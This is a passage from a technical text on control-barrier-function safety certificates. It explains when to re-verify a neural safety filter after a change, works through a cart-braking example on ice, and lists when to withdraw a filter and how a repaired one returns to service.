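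None of these methods was built for barrier conditions, which also contain the network's gradient and the dynamics, so their savings for certificates are still estimates.

### When to verify locally, fully or not at all

The barrier condition at a state depends only on B, its gradient, the dynamics and the action limits at that state. If none of these has changed there, the old proof still holds there. This gives a simple rule for most changes:

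| Change | What to verify again |
|---|---|
| A measured disturbance is smaller than the proof assumed | Nothing |
| A fixed obstacle appears | A new local certificate and its interfaces |
| The dynamics change in one known part of the domain | That part |
| The verified domain has to grow | The added part, and whatever keeps the state inside the new domain |
| The network's weights change, even by rounding | The whole domain, starting from the old splits |
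| Brakes, payload or slopes exceed their assumed range | The whole domain, after new measurements |

Suppose ice limits the cart's guaranteed braking to 2 m/s² on one stretch of track. Full braking there gives h' = −v/2, so with α(h) = h the condition holds wherever h ≥ v/2. If the ice lies 40 to 50 m from the wall, h is at least 22 m even at 12 m/s, and the condition requires only 6 m, so a local check passes and the old certificate can stay in use. If the ice lies 14 to 18 m from the wall, the check fails. A cart that reaches this ice at 12 m/s with h = 0 hits the wall at 4 m/s, even with full braking.

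A local check is valid only if engineers know which states the change could affect. If ice may appear anywhere, the change could affect the whole domain. The same is true when an alarm has no known cause, because whatever triggered it may also affect other states.

Engineers should withdraw the filter, and with it every controller that relies on it, in any of these cases:

- The monitor has raised an alarm and nobody has found the cause.
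- The plant has left the assumed range and no one has measured a new bound.
- Verification has refuted the certificate, or has ended with undecided regions that the machine can reach.
- The fallback depends on the premise that failed.
- Alarms continue after a repair more often than the permitted false-alarm rate explains.

Once a certificate is found invalid, the machine should stop, or continue only within limits that the fallback can guarantee by itself. For the cart with the 3 m/s² emergency brake and a half-second delay, that could mean driving no faster than 2 m/s and staying at least 1.7 m from the wall at that speed. Switching off only the filter would leave the controller running without protection. Keeping a filter with a wrong model can be even worse. In race-car simulations by Vamsi and colleagues, such a filter caused far more unsafe episodes than the planner had alone.

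A repaired filter can return to service once its new proof is complete and the machine's current state lies in the new certified set. Before that, the operators should repeat the manoeuvre that exposed the fault, at a safe distance and with the repaired filter running, because the new error bounds came from data recorded with the old filter.
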